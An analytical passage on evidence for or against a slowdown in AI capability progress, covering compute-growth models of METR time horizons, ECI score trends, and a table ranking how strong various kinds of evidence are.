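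The best test of release delay requires access to internal models. METR had that access at Anthropic and found faster progress, which is good evidence that there was no slowdown there that the public trend missed. Similar assessments at OpenAI and Google would show whether that was true more widely.

### Slower growth in computing power

Developers have been increasing their computing power very quickly. If that growth slowed, capabilities could improve more slowly even with ample data and no safety delays. This is the main alternative to all the other explanations for a slowdown. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how large the effect might be.

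In their model, the time horizon *Y* depends on training computation *C* multiplied by *A*, which stands for the quality of the training methods:

$$Y=F(AC)$$

Better methods come from experiments, and experiments also need computing power. If *E* is the computing power spent on experiments, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The constant β represents how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve, and λ represents how much more computing power speeds up the search. After a while, *A* grows at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. If developers divide their computing power between training and experiments in constant proportions, the growth rates satisfy

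$$g_Y=\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_C$$

Here ε is the percentage gain in the time horizon from 1% more training computation, with the methods held fixed. The extra factor in brackets is there because more computing power both allows larger training runs and improves the methods. If ε, λ and β are constant, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

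For example, Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and cite a value of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, the horizon doubles about every seven months if computing power grows fourfold a year. If computing power grows only twofold a year, its exponential growth rate is halved and the horizon takes nearly 14 months to double.

To check whether ε is constant, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training methods were nearly the same. Ten times the computation nearly tripled the horizon. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, and 95% after a correction for models trained on too little or too much text for their size. But the comparison covers only two families, and most of the horizons are estimates from other benchmarks. The gains also levelled off a little among the largest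 models.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which computing power grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows. Under the model, a 50% horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month arrives seven years late. If the levelling-off is real, the delays are longer. For example, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% success rises from two years to seven. On these projections, slower growth in computing power would explain a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 only if OpenAI had fallen short of its plans.

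Recent progress is hard to reconcile with the idea that time horizons grow in strict proportion to computing power. In the data Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's computing power and time horizons grew at almost the same rate. METR's latest doubling time implies that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, so if proportionality held, computing power for research would also have to grow about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's newsletter, however, had noted that capabilities were rising without much growth in training computation. A new method such as reasoning can apparently produce more progress from the same computing power, at least for a time. This weakens the forecast of long delays, but there is still reason to expect some delay.

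The model also assumes that computing power, not researchers' labour, limits the development of better methods. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of computing power still cut growth in the horizon by about 45%. But the model rules out AI researchers continuing to accelerate progress on a fixed supply of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's roughly doubled pace already contradicts the strongest claims that computing power limits research. That pace doesn't rule out a limit that appears later, or methods that work only with much larger training runs. The argument also relies on METR's guess that AI caused most of the acceleration.

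A graph of ECI scores against computing power, rather than time, would help distinguish slower growth in computing power from a data shortage. Suppose computing power has been growing tenfold a year and each tenfold increase adds 14 ECI points. If growth then slows to tenfold every two years, the frontier gains only 7 points a year, but each tenfold increase still adds 14, so the line bends only on the graph against time. If computing power keeps growing tenfold a year and a text shortage halves the gains, the line bends on both graphs. Better methods would also raise scores, so researchers would have to compare models with similar methods, as Whitfill and colleagues did. The leading developers would also have to disclose their computing power, or outsiders would have to estimate it well.

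### Strong, weak and worthless graphs

The strongest evidence would be a graph that compares new models with a trend line and uncertainty interval published before those models appeared. The tasks and scoring should stay the same, and the records should come from more than one developer. The result should also hold when any one model is removed. Epoch AI applied a version of this last test in its April 2026 study of acceleration, dropping each model in turn to see whether the best curve changed.

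Agreement between the ECI and the time horizon would also help. The two graphs get their units in different ways, so they are unlikely to bend at the same date just because their units change size, the problem Lewis (2026) raises in *General capability*. But the graphs share some weaknesses because both rely heavily on programming, so analysts can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios together.

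A few months without a new ECI record is weak evidence of a slowdown, because such gaps occur even when progress is fast. Between September 2024 and November 2026, there were three gaps of at least 86 days. If Naam's comparison with real work inside OpenAI showed a full year of slow growth instead of four months, that would be much stronger evidence, even if the benchmarks kept rising.

A graph of a model's failures on one date does not show how fast models are improving. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This result matters to anyone thinking of replacing staff, but it would be just as likely after a year of fast progress as after a year of slow progress if the models had started far enough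 below the standard.

| Strength | Evidence for a slowdown | Evidence against a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | For a year, new ECI records stay close to a 7-point line published in advance, and the time horizon's doubling time lengthens to seven months on unchanged tasks | For a year, new ECI records stay close to or above a 14-point line published in advance, and the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months on unchanged tasks |
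| Strong | No new ECI record by August 2027 | Several records above a line fitted before their release, as in autumn 2026 |
| Weak | Three months without a record, or one flagship model below the trend | One model far above the trend, or a very long time horizon with a wide interval |
| Worthless | A gain of one point on a benchmark where models already score 98%, or a list of things that models still get wrong | A time-horizon curve that gets steeper on a linear axis, or a launch chart on which a new model beats its predecessor |
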